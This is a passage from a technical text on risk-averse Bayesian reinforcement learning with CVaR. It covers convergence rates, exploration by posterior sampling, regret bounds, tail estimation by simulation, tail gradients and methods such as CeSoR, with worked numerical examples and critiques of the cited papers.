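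The simplification unrealistically assumes that the environment draws a new p from the same posterior at every step, even when the agent returns to a state it has just left. Past transitions then contain no information about future ones, so the agent plans as if it will learn nothing along the way. This is the "never updated" case of the ten-step task, the most pessimistic criterion compared there.

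In its reweighting form, CVaR for each state-action pair is the lowest average value that can be reached by reweighting the posterior density by a factor of at most 1/α. The averages of the transition probabilities p under these reweightings form a set around the posterior mean, and the planner uses the worst member of that set for each pair. With a fixed posterior, solving a Bayesian risk MDP based on CVaR is therefore worst-case planning over a limited set of transition probabilities. More observations narrow the posterior, which shrinks the set.

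### How fast the gap closes

In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the same two researchers worked out the rate for a fixed policy. Let n(s) be the number of observed transitions from state s under the policy's action, and let D(s) be the standard deviation of the next state's value under the true probabilities. For large n(s), using CVaR instead of the true probabilities for one step in s changes the value by about

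γ · D(s)/√n(s) · (Z − φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α).

Z is a standard normal variable that reflects which data the agent happened to see. The last term is the multiplier for normally distributed model values from the earlier table. The total gap is the sum of these one-step changes over all states, each weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to that state.

For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the action's true value is 7.2, and D is 10 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 4. After 100 observations, γD/√n is 0.36. The table shows how far the cautious value falls below the true value on average, and the share of data sets in which it is above the true value.

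| Tail level α | Average gap, 100 observations | Average gap, 400 observations | Data sets with a value above the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.4% |

Quadrupling the number of observations halves the gap at every tail level. The last column does not depend on the number of observations, because the bias and the noise from the data shrink at the same rate. Averaged over data sets, the cautious value is never above the true one, but it can be for a single data set, contrary to the paper's description.

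The theorem itself is in matrix form. Let N be the total number of observations, P the policy's transition matrix, I the identity matrix and V_α the cautious value. As N grows,

√N · (I − γP)(V_α − V) approaches a normal distribution with mean γλ and standard deviations γσ(s),

where λ(s) = −σ(s) · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α, and σ(s) is D(s) divided by the square root of the share of observations that come from s. Solving for V_α gives V *plus* (I − γP)⁻¹γλ/√N. The paper's equation 7 has a minus sign in front of this term. Since λ is already negative and the inverse matrix has no negative entries, the minus would put the cautious value above the true one. The theorem and the paper's own explanation both require the plus.

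The result assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards, a Dirichlet prior with all counts equal to 1, and independent observations. In every state, the number of observations of the policy's chosen action must also grow in proportion to N. To test the theorem, the researchers generated 500 data sets of each size in a small grid world, and the gaps approached the predicted normal distribution. The smallest data sets had 10,000 observations, so the test does not show how accurate the formula is when data are scarce and caution matters most.

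The formula also shows that nesting can make a criterion more cautious than a static CVaR over models. Suppose a route passes once through ten states like the one in the example, each with 100 observations of its own, with no discounting between them. At α = 0.1, the nested criterion subtracts 0.63 for each state, or 6.3 in total, because it allows for bad luck in all ten states at once. But the errors in the ten states are independent, so they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only √10 × 0.36, or about 1.14. A static CVaR over models would subtract 1.75 times this, or 2.0.

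Wang and Zhou's earlier paper has a bound for finite data, which also covers the gap between the best cautious value and the best true value. With rewards of at most R in size, |S| states and at least n observations of every pair of state and action, the gap is at most

n^(−1/3) · √(|S|/α) · 5|S|R/(1 − γ)²

with probability at least 1 − n^(−1/3) · √(|S|/α). The bound proves that the gap vanishes but has little use as a number. With 16 states, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, the probability reaches 90% only at about two million observations per pair. At that point the bound on the gap is 200R, although no policy can have a value above 5R.

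### Learning from a stream of observations

A plan based on a fixed posterior goes out of date when new data arrive. Wang and Zhou's main algorithm therefore updates the posterior and the plan in turns. It estimates a Q-function, which gives the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each stage has two parts:

1. A batch of real transitions arrives, and the program adds them to the Dirichlet counts. Some existing policy produces these data, and the learner has no control over it.
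2. For every pair of state and action, the program draws several transition distributions from the posterior and calculates the value of the pair under each. It averages the worst fraction α of these values and moves the current estimate of Q part of the way towards the result. It may repeat this several times before the next batch.

The program simulates only in the second part, by drawing from the posterior, so no trial in the real environment depends on the unfinished policy.

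An average over the worst few draws is a biased estimate of CVaR. If a pair keeps receiving observations, its posterior narrows and the bias disappears without more draws. A pair that receives none keeps a wide posterior, so the program adds one draw for it at each update. When new data arrive for that pair, the program removes one draw per update, down to a fixed minimum.

With step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge with probability 1 to a limit that depends on the data. If the stream contains infinitely many observations of every state-action pair, the limit is the optimal Q-function of the true environment, and no caution remains. But if the existing policy stops trying some action, the posterior for that action never becomes certain, and the learner stays cautious about it forever. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

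Wang and Zhou tested the algorithm on a coin-guessing game and on an inventory problem with a capacity of 10 units. In the inventory problem, the algorithm started with 20 observations and received five more at each of 60 stages. With α = 0.2, the CVaR policy had a lower mean value than a risk-neutral Bayesian learner, but its value varied less between runs. It had a higher mean value and less variation than two distributionally robust methods, but those methods kept a fixed set of distributions, so part of the advantage came from using the new data.

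In another test, all the methods had to rely on 30 old observations, and the mean demand could change after training. Wang and Zhou report that the CVaR policy did better than the risk-neutral one in adverse conditions. The robust methods did even better in those conditions but worse in the others. The test's description is inconsistent, since it gives a range of mean demand from 3 to 5 but places the adverse cases below 3.

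### When the agent collects its own data

If the agent's own actions produce the data, its caution can keep it from making the observations that would remove that caution. Suppose the agent can choose between the uncertain action from the example, with a true value of 7.2, and a safe action known to be worth 7. After 100 observations in the expected proportions, the CVaR of the uncertain action at α = 0.1 is about 6.57, or 0.63 below its true value. An agent that always picks the action with the highest CVaR therefore chooses the safe one. It would take about 1,000 observations of the uncertain action to reduce the gap below 0.2, which would raise its CVaR above 7. But the agent stops observing that action, so the gap stays at 0.63. The convergence theorem does not apply here because it requires the data to keep growing.

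The algorithm in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* avoids this trap by deliberately using a rough estimate of the tail. Before each episode, it draws n models from the posterior, where n is 1/α rounded up. It then solves the Bellman equation using the CVaR of these n draws instead of the exact CVaR, follows the resulting policy for a fixed number of steps and updates the posterior. If 1/α is a whole number, the worst fraction α of the draws is a single draw, so each action gets its lowest value among the draws. Sometimes even the lowest value for an uncertain action is high enough that the agent tries it.

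At α = 1, the agent draws a single model from the posterior and acts as if it were true. This is Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, a standard method of exploration. If we treat the posterior in the example as normal, the probability of trying the uncertain action is as follows.

| Tail level α | Draws | Exact CVaR of the uncertain action | Probability of trying it |
|---|---|---|---|
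| 1 | 1 | 7.20 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.91 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.70 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.57 | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.24 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

The agent tries the action only if all n draws are above 7, so the probability that it does so falls exponentially in 1/α. At α = 0.1 the agent still explores, though slowly at first. If the observed proportions stay the same, the probability rises to 24% after 400 observations and to 67% after 1,000. At α = 0.01 the agent almost never tries the action.

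### Two meanings of regret

The researchers proved bounds for a simpler problem, the contextual bandit. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a context described by d numbers, chooses one of K actions and receives a reward whose mean is a linear function of the context. The agent's choice doesn't affect later contexts. The researchers measured performance by two kinds of regret.

Conventional regret compares the agent's action in each round with the one that has the highest true expected reward. Bayesian risk regret compares their CVaRs under the current posterior:

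sum over rounds of [ highest CVaR of any action − CVaR of the chosen action ].

An agent that always takes the action with the highest exact CVaR has zero Bayesian risk regret, even if this means it never leaves the safe action. Low Bayesian risk regret therefore shows that an agent follows the cautious criterion, but not that it learns the best action.

For α up to 0.5, the bound on Bayesian risk regret grows like √T · log T as T increases and like 1/α as α shrinks. As in the k-of-N game with k = 1, the lowest of n draws is on average at least as high as the CVaR. The estimate for the chosen action is therefore at least the highest CVaR on average, so the regret cannot exceed the error in that estimate. This error shrinks with every observation of the action. The proof replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1.

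The bound on conventional regret grows with T like √T times a power of log T, but it contains the factor

(4√π · e)^(1 + 1/α).

This factor is about 370 at α = 1, 7,200 at α = 0.5 and 1.4 × 10¹⁴ at α = 0.1. The paper's text describes the growth as e^(1/α), which greatly understates it because the base is about 19, not 2.7. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret after T rounds is at most T, and at α = 0.1 the bound is informative only after more than 10²⁸ rounds. The true regret may be much smaller than the bound, but the exponential form has a real cause. The factor comes from the probability that all n draws are high, the same event that makes exploration rare in the table.

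Neither bound extends to the full algorithm for MDPs. The researchers could not show that the estimate based on a few draws is high enough on average when CVaR is nested over many steps. They instead proved a bound for a modified version that adds a bonus to the value of each rarely tried state-action pair. The bound on this version's conventional regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, and depends on α only through the square root of a logarithm.

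The dependence on α is weak because the bonus outweighs the caution. With 16 states, four actions, γ = 0.8, α = 0.1, a million steps and a 5% chance of failure, the bonus for a state-action pair stays above 5 until the agent has tried the pair about 20,000 times. No value can exceed 5 when rewards are at most 1, so until then the agent treats the pair as if it might be the best possible, whatever its CVaR.

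Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) raise the same objection to such bonuses in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. The bonuses are largest early on, when data are scarce and robustness is most valuable. A learner can also have low tail regret without acting cautiously, since Bongole, Zamani and colleagues obtain their upper bound from an optimistic algorithm that does not use the prior.

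### Bandits and a frozen lake

The evidence for the version without a bonus is experimental. The bandit test had ten actions and contexts of three numbers, with results averaged over 200 runs. At α = 0.5 and 0.2, the cautious algorithm had lower conventional regret than Thompson sampling. At α = 0.1, it had the lowest regret of all after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. It had lower Bayesian risk regret than Thompson sampling at all three levels, as expected, since it was designed for that measure.

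The bound on conventional regret holds only if the algorithm artificially widens its posterior. This widening made both the cautious algorithm and Thompson sampling perform much worse, so the version without it is preferable despite lacking the guarantee.

The second test was a variant of Frozen Lake, a standard game on a 4 × 4 grid. A player on slippery ice tries to reach a goal and can fall into one of four holes. Each attempt to leave a hole succeeds with an unknown probability, and if that probability is low, escaping may take many attempts. The player also has to learn how slippery the ice is and where it will restart after reaching the goal. The researchers ran each setting 500 times and computed a new plan every ten steps.

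| Probability of escape per attempt | Tail level with the lowest regret |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 |

The experiment compared Thompson sampling with α levels of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. The levels 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 had lower regret than Thompson sampling at every escape probability, but 0.01 did not. A very cautious player avoids dangerous holes before it knows how dangerous they are. If escape is easy, though, a route that risks a fall may be shorter, and the player learns that holes are harmless by falling in. The best α therefore depends on the escape probability, which the player does not know at the start.

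The comparison also doesn't show what caused the improvement. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious, but it also makes its choices less random because the agent uses more draws. Thompson sampling may explore too much on these tasks, in which case reducing the randomness could itself improve performance. Averaging the n draws instead of taking the lowest would separate the two effects, but the researchers did not test this.

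More caution also takes more computation. A run took 10 seconds with Thompson sampling, 34 seconds at α = 0.1 and 253 seconds at α = 0.01. Even in the most dangerous lake, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced regret only slightly.

### Changing the level during learning

The bandit results, where α = 0.1 was best early and worst late, suggest that a fixed level is a poor choice for a long-running learner. Song and colleagues replace CVaR with a quantile of the posterior and raise the quantile as data accumulate, especially for pairs the agent has rarely tried. Unlike CVaR, which is never above the mean, a high quantile is optimistic about uncertain actions.

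Suppose the safe action is again worth 7, and an uncertain action has a posterior mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 0.36. Early in learning, the agent judges the uncertain action by its 10% quantile, which is 6.34, and avoids it. Later, the agent uses the 80% quantile, which is 7.10, so it tries the action and finds out whether its true value is higher than the posterior mean. A CVaR criterion would not choose this action at any tail level, because CVaR cannot exceed the mean, which is below 7.

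Song and colleagues prove that the regret of this method, averaged over the prior, grows like √T up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds whether they measure regret against the best policy for the true environment or against the best cautious value. They report strong results in an environment that requires long exploration and in one that heavily penalizes exploratory mistakes.

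## What it costs to estimate a tail

Most of the formulas so far assume that the planner can calculate a policy's CVaR exactly. Usually a program can only estimate it, by drawing models from the posterior and simulating the policy in each one. Estimating a tail takes more computation than estimating a mean, because few of the draws fall in the tail and randomness within each model can look like uncertainty about the model. Training a policy only on the tail also gives it few successful episodes to learn from. More computation helps with these problems, but it can't correct a posterior that is wrong about the bad models.

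### Few draws in the tail

Suppose the program can calculate a policy's value exactly in each model. It draws N models, sorts the values and averages the lowest αN. With 100 models and α = 0.1, the estimate is an average of ten values, and the other 90 only show where the tail ends.

The threshold form gives the size of the random error. A small mistake in the threshold has no first-order effect, so for large N the estimate behaves like an average of x − (x − V)⁺/α over all the draws, with x fixed at the VaR. Its standard error is therefore

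√Var((x − V)⁺) / (α√N).

The table applies this to model values that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

| Tail level α | Standard error with 1,000 models | Models needed for a standard error of 0.032 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | 2,340 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 3,710 |
| 0.05 | 0.078 | 6,080 |
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 21,050 |

Other distributions can give larger errors. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is positive with probability at most α, so its variance is at most α. Wang and colleagues also use this step. The standard error is then at most 1/√(αN), which scales as it would for an average of αN draws.

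A standard error is an approximation for large N. For a guarantee, one can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, applied to CVaR in reinforcement learning. Let F(v) be the true probability of a value at or below v. With probability at least 1 − δ, F(v) exceeds the corresponding share of the draws by at most

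ε = √(log(1/δ)/(2N))

for every v at once. A cautious program can therefore take a probability of ε away from the best draws and put it on the worst possible value. With 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.039. At α = 0.1, the worst possible value then fills 39% of the tail, and the lowest 61 draws fill the rest.

A formula from Bastani, Ma and colleagues, in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, shows how far this can move the estimate. For values between 0 and 1,

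CVaR_α(V) = 1 − ∫₀¹ min(1, F(v)/α) dv,

so an error of ε in F changes CVaR by at most ε/α. If ε is as large as α, the guarantee only repeats that no value is below the worst possible one. To get anything better with 95% confidence, the program needs 150 models at α = 0.1 and about 15,000 at α = 0.01. Wang and colleagues prove a sharper inequality for bounded variables, in which the main error term grows like 1/√α instead of 1/α as α shrinks.

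### Why the estimate is too high on average

The estimate also has a bias. In the threshold form, the program picks the threshold that gives the highest result on its own draws. For any fixed threshold the average over possible samples is correct, but the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages:

E[ max over x of { x − (1/(αN)) Σ (x − Vᵢ)⁺ } ] ≥ CVaR_α(V).

An estimate from few draws is therefore too optimistic on average. Its expected value is the score of the k-of-N game from the section on sampled models. In the ten-model example, where CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1, that score was 2.44 with five draws and 1.35 with 50. Wang and Zhou designed their online learner to use such rough estimates to explore.

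For normally distributed values, the bias shrinks roughly as 1/N, faster than the random error. With 100 draws, the estimated penalty averages 1.73 standard deviations at α = 0.1, where the true value is 1.755, and 2.51 at α = 0.01, where the true value is 2.67.

The optimiser's curse adds a larger error in the same direction. Suppose 20 policies are equally good, and their CVaR estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.19, as with 100 draws at α = 0.1. The highest estimate is then 0.36 too high on average. A program should therefore draw new models to evaluate the policy it has chosen.

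### Simulation noise that looks like model risk

If the program cannot calculate model values exactly, it has to estimate each one from M simulated episodes. Let s be the standard deviation of the true model values and σ the standard deviation of the return within a model. The average of M returns equals the model value plus noise with variance σ²/M, so the estimated values have a standard deviation of

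√(s² + σ²/M).

For normal distributions with s = 1, σ = 5 and α = 0.1, the true penalty for model uncertainty is 1.76. The estimate from many models is 8.95 with one run per model, 2.48 with 25 runs and 1.96 with 100. Drawing more models does not correct the overestimate, because each new model's estimated value is just as noisy.

With one run per model, the estimate converges to CVaR over both models and chance (c). That is enough for a designer who wants (c), but one who wants CVaR over models (a) may choose the wrong policy. Suppose the policy in this example has a mean of 10, and a second policy has a mean of 8, the same s and σ = 1. The first has the higher CVaR over models, 8.2 against 6.2. With one run per model, the estimates are 1.1 and 5.5, so the program picks the second. With 25 runs per model, they are 7.5 and 6.2, so it picks the first.

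Banks have the same problem when they estimate the tail risk of a portfolio. They draw many market scenarios and need a separate simulation to value the portfolio in each one. In *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, Gordy and Juneja (2010) analysed such nested simulations and asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between scenarios and runs per scenario. The table shows how 10,000 runs can be divided for the first policy.

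| Models | Runs per model | Average estimated penalty (true value 1.76) | Standard deviation of the estimate | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 8.95 | 0.1 | 7.19 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.28 | 0.1 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.93 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.56 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

The best split is near 100 models with 100 runs each. With more models, the estimate of each model's value is too noisy, and with fewer, too few models fall in the tail.

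Suppose a budget of B runs is split evenly across N models, with M runs per model, so that B = NM. For a large budget, the bias from noise is proportional to 1/M and the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/N, or M/B. The sum of squared bias and variance is smallest when M grows as B^(1/3) and N as B^(2/3). With eight times the budget, the best split has twice as many runs per model and four times as many models, which halves the root-mean-square error.

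Gordy and Juneja also proposed a jackknife correction, which estimates the bias by leaving out some of the runs. In the example, the expected penalty with many models is 1.96 using 100 runs per model and 2.15 using 50 of them. Halving the number of runs roughly doubles the bias, so the difference of 0.19 estimates the bias with 100 runs. Subtracting it from 1.96 gives 1.77. In a small MDP, dynamic programming can calculate a fixed policy's value in each model exactly, so this bias does not arise.

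### The gradient of a tail

The estimates so far are for a fixed policy. To improve a policy, a program needs the gradient of CVaR, which appeared in the section on sampled models. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived it for continuous returns by following the edge of the tail. Let f(g) be the density of the return for a policy with parameter u, and let x be its VaR. Both depend on u, but the probability below x is always α:

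∫ f(g) dg = α, integrating up to x.

Differentiating both sides with respect to u gives

∫ ∂f/∂u dg + f(x) · ∂x/∂u = 0.

CVaR is the integral of g · f(g) up to x, divided by α, so its derivative is

(1/α) · [ ∫ g · ∂f/∂u dg + x · f(x) · ∂x/∂u ].

By the first equation, f(x) · ∂x/∂u equals −∫ ∂f/∂u dg. Substituting this leaves (1/α) ∫ (g − x) · ∂f/∂u dg, and since ∂f/∂u = f · ∂log f/∂u, the gradient is

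E[ (G − x) · ∂log f/∂u | G ≤ x ].

Tamar and colleagues show that without the subtraction of x the error can be arbitrarily large.

The density of the return is usually unknown, but the result also holds with the probability of the whole episode instead. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over steps, and only the policy's action probabilities depend on u, so the transition probabilities drop out of the gradient. If a program draws a model from the posterior before each episode, the draw does not depend on u either, so the formula gives the gradient of CVaR over both the choice of model and the randomness within the episode (c).

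In practice, the program estimates x from the same batch of episodes, which biases the gradient. Tamar and colleagues show that this bias is at most of order 1/√N for N episodes. Their algorithm converges to a local optimum if the batches keep growing, though this growth can be very slow. With a step size of 1/i at update i, a batch of (log i)⁴ episodes is enough.

One test of the method used a version of Tetris that gave 1 point for clearing a single line and 16 for clearing four at once. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, the resulting policy had a lower average score overall but a higher average in its worst 5% of games. It created fewer deep gaps in the stack, which bring many points if the right piece arrives but raise the stack if it does not.

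### Why a learner can miss its own successes

The tail gradient discards most of the data. EPOpt, for example, keeps 24 of 240 episodes at α = 0.1. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg et al. (2022) describe a more serious problem they call "blindness to success".

In the Guarded Maze, an agent receives 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The average deduction over all episodes is only 6.4, so the short path has the best mean score. In the worst 5% of episodes the deduction averages about 76, so at α = 0.05 the agent should take the long path.

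The agent trained with the standard tail gradient did not learn to take the long path. It took that path in up to half of the episodes in a training batch, but none of these were among the worst 5% that the update uses. In most updates, the worst 5% were all episodes in which the agent wandered until it had lost 32 points. Their returns equalled the estimated VaR, so the factor G − x was zero and the policy did not change.

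Greenberg and colleagues prove that a learner is unlikely to escape from this situation. Suppose the lowest fraction β of returns are all equal, with β greater than α. The probability that the learner escapes within n updates of N episodes is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25, batches of 400 and a million updates, the bound is below 10⁻⁷. Larger batches reduce it further because they make the estimated VaR more likely to equal the constant return.

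The problem arises because episodes can fall in the tail through bad conditions or through the learner's own bad actions. A learner should prepare for an expensive guard, but it should not learn only from episodes in which it wandered about. When the objective is CVaR over models, this is another reason to rank models by their average over several runs, since the successful episodes in a bad model then count too.

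### Tightening the tail and sampling bad cases

One remedy is to start with a large tail and then shrink it. Greenberg and colleagues lower the level α steadily from 1 to its target over the first 80% of training, while Rajeswaran and colleagues switch from 1 to the target in a single step. In the Guarded Maze, lowering α gradually exposed the learner to successful episodes. Used alone, though, it led the learner to take the short path, because the learner was not cautious enough for most of training.

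Another remedy is importance sampling, in which the program draws bad cases more often and corrects for this by weighting the samples, as EPOpt does when it updates its distribution over models. In Tetris at α = 0.01, where a batch of 200 games contains only two tail episodes, importance sampling made Tamar and colleagues' method converge more than twice as fast.

Greenberg and colleagues use an adaptive version based on the cross-entropy method. After each batch, their program refits its sampling distribution to the conditions of the worst episodes. It still draws 20% of the episodes from the original distribution, in case different conditions become the hard ones as the policy improves. If it could sample exactly from the tail, the variance of the gradient would fall to at most α times its previous value, which would make up for the discarded data. The actual gain is smaller because the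 sampler only approximates the tail.

In the maze, this sampling alone failed because the learner still ignored its successes. The full algorithm, CeSoR, which combines the sampling with gradual tightening, learned the long path.

In a second task, the agent drove behind an erratic leader that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR's average cost in the worst 1% of episodes (α = 0.01) was 28% lower than the baselines'. The standard tail gradient did worse on this measure than a learner that maximised the mean. In a third task, the agent decided how many servers to run. It always ran eight when trained with the standard tail gradient, whereas with CeSoR it ran five and added more when demand peaked. CeSoR achieved a better CVaR with a smaller loss in the mean.

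CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions. A program that samples models from a posterior has this control, since it can choose which models to simulate. Suppose a bad model has a posterior probability of 0.01. A sample of 100 models drawn from the posterior misses it 37% of the time. A sampler that draws the bad model half of the time will hardly ever miss it, and gives each episode from that model a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

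Extreme weights can make training unstable, so Greenberg and colleagues limit them to between 0.2 and 5. In this example, the limit would give the bad model ten times its proper weight.

### Learning from every episode

More recent methods change the reward instead, so that all episodes contribute. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) compares several of them. Return capping, for example, replaces the return G with min(G, x), where x is the VaR of the best policy. For a fixed x, maximising the average capped return is the same as minimising the average amount by which the return falls below x. The learner can receive the capped return step by step, as the increase in min(reward so far, x), and can use an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm. But x is usually unknown until the problem has been solved.

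Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles from 0 to α. It combines the usual tail gradient with a second gradient that raises these quantiles. A neural network estimates the quantiles of the future return in each state, and it trains on every transition, whether the episode went well or badly. The second gradient can fade out during training, leaving only the tail gradient.

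The tests used only 20 episodes per update, so the tail contained two episodes at α = 0.1 and four at α = 0.2. In a maze with a very noisy reward in one cell of the short path, the plain tail gradient failed at α = 0.1, again because the worst returns were all equal. Return capping reached high returns but did not settle on the safe path in all ten training runs, even with the correct x. Luo and Delage's method quickly found a stable, safe policy.

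In a simulated moon landing at α = 0.2, only the paper's method ended up almost always landing on the side without reward noise. On a pendulum task, the plain tail gradient did learn to avoid the noisy region, but more slowly. There is no proof that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

In these experiments, the bad outcomes in the tail come from chance rather than from uncertainty about the model. If a program drew a new model for each episode, return capping would optimise CVaR over both chance and model uncertainty (c), because the cap applies to the return of a single episode. To optimise CVaR over models alone, the cap would have to apply to the model value, which can't be determined from a single episode.

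### Five networks are not a tail

Many learners represent model uncertainty with an ensemble of a few neural networks. With five equally weighted members, CVaR at any tail level α up to 0.2 is the lowest of the five values, so choosing α = 0.1 gives the same result as choosing α = 0.2.

Even if the five members were independent draws from the true posterior, the result would be less cautious than the designer intended. The probability that none of them comes from the worst tenth of models is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For normally distributed values, the lowest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. This equals the CVaR penalty at α = 0.3, whereas the penalty at α = 0.1 is 1.755 standard deviations. An ensemble needs 29 members for a 95% chance of including at least one model from the worst tenth, and 299 for the worst hundredth.

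1R2R can draw many possible next states from its ensemble, so its tail at each step can contain more than one outcome. This represents chance in more detail, but the draws still come from the same few models.

Ensemble members are also not usually draws from a posterior. They typically learn from the same or overlapping data and differ mainly in their random starting weights. If they all make the same mistake in a region without data, their values agree and the estimated tail is too narrow. Suppose the true standard deviation of the model value is 2 and the ensemble's is 1. At α = 0.1, the penalty should be 3.5, but the estimate converges to 1.76 as the ensemble grows. A smaller α can increase the penalty, but to choose it the designer would have to know how far the ensemble understates the uncertainty.

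### How a small tail slows learning

Rare failures also make it harder to learn from the real environment. Wang and colleagues measure this difficulty by regret, defined here as the gap between the best possible CVaR and the CVaR of the policy used, summed over all episodes. They consider a single unknown MDP with returns between 0 and 1, so the tail reflects only randomness in outcomes within that MDP.

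Suppose one action returns 1 with probability 0.90 and another with probability 0.95, and both otherwise return 0. At α = 0.1, failures make up all of the first action's tail and half of the second's, so the CVaRs are 0 and 0.5. At α = 0.01, success probabilities of 0.990 and 0.995 give the same CVaRs. But failures are now ten times rarer, so the learner needs about ten times as many attempts to find out which action is better.

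Wang and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound for problems with A actions and K episodes. For any learner and any α below 0.5, there is a problem with a single state in which the expected regret is at least

√((A − 1)K/α) / (24e),

provided K is at least √((A − 1)/(8α)). For some larger problems with S states, S(A − 1) takes the place of A − 1.

Bastani and colleagues gave the first upper bound on regret for CVaR, and it is proportional to 1/α. The factor comes from their integral formula, which can multiply an error in the distribution of returns by up to 1/α. The regret bound for Wang and colleagues' algorithm grows more slowly with the number of states. It is of order √(SAK)/α, or √(SAK/α) if the returns have a continuous distribution whose density never gets too close to zero (both up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms).

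The second rate matches the lower bound. To keep the same average regret per episode at α = 0.01 as at α = 1, a learner needs about 100 times as many episodes at the second rate, but 10,000 times as many at the first. It is an open question whether the second rate holds without the continuity condition. The proof relies on the learner locating the VaR, which can be impossible if the distribution has gaps, as in the ten-model example at α = 0.2.

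Learners can reduce the amount of data they need in practice by exploring more deliberately. Keramati and colleagues use the same inequality as the cautious program above, but in the opposite direction. Their agent moves probability from the worst returns to the best possible one, and moves more for actions it has rarely tried. In simulations of machine replacement, diabetes and HIV treatment, it found good CVaR policies substantially faster than agents with simpler exploration strategies. The method has no regret bound, and its optimism makes it unsuitable if a single failure during learning would be catastrophic.

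When the tail contains uncertain models, how fast the bound grows as α shrinks depends on the learner's objective. Bongole and Zamani's upper bound grows only like log(1/α), but their learner optimizes mean return, so it does not have to estimate the probability of rare failures. Wang and Zhou's agent optimizes CVaR over the posterior, and the bound on its Bayesian risk regret grows like 1/α.
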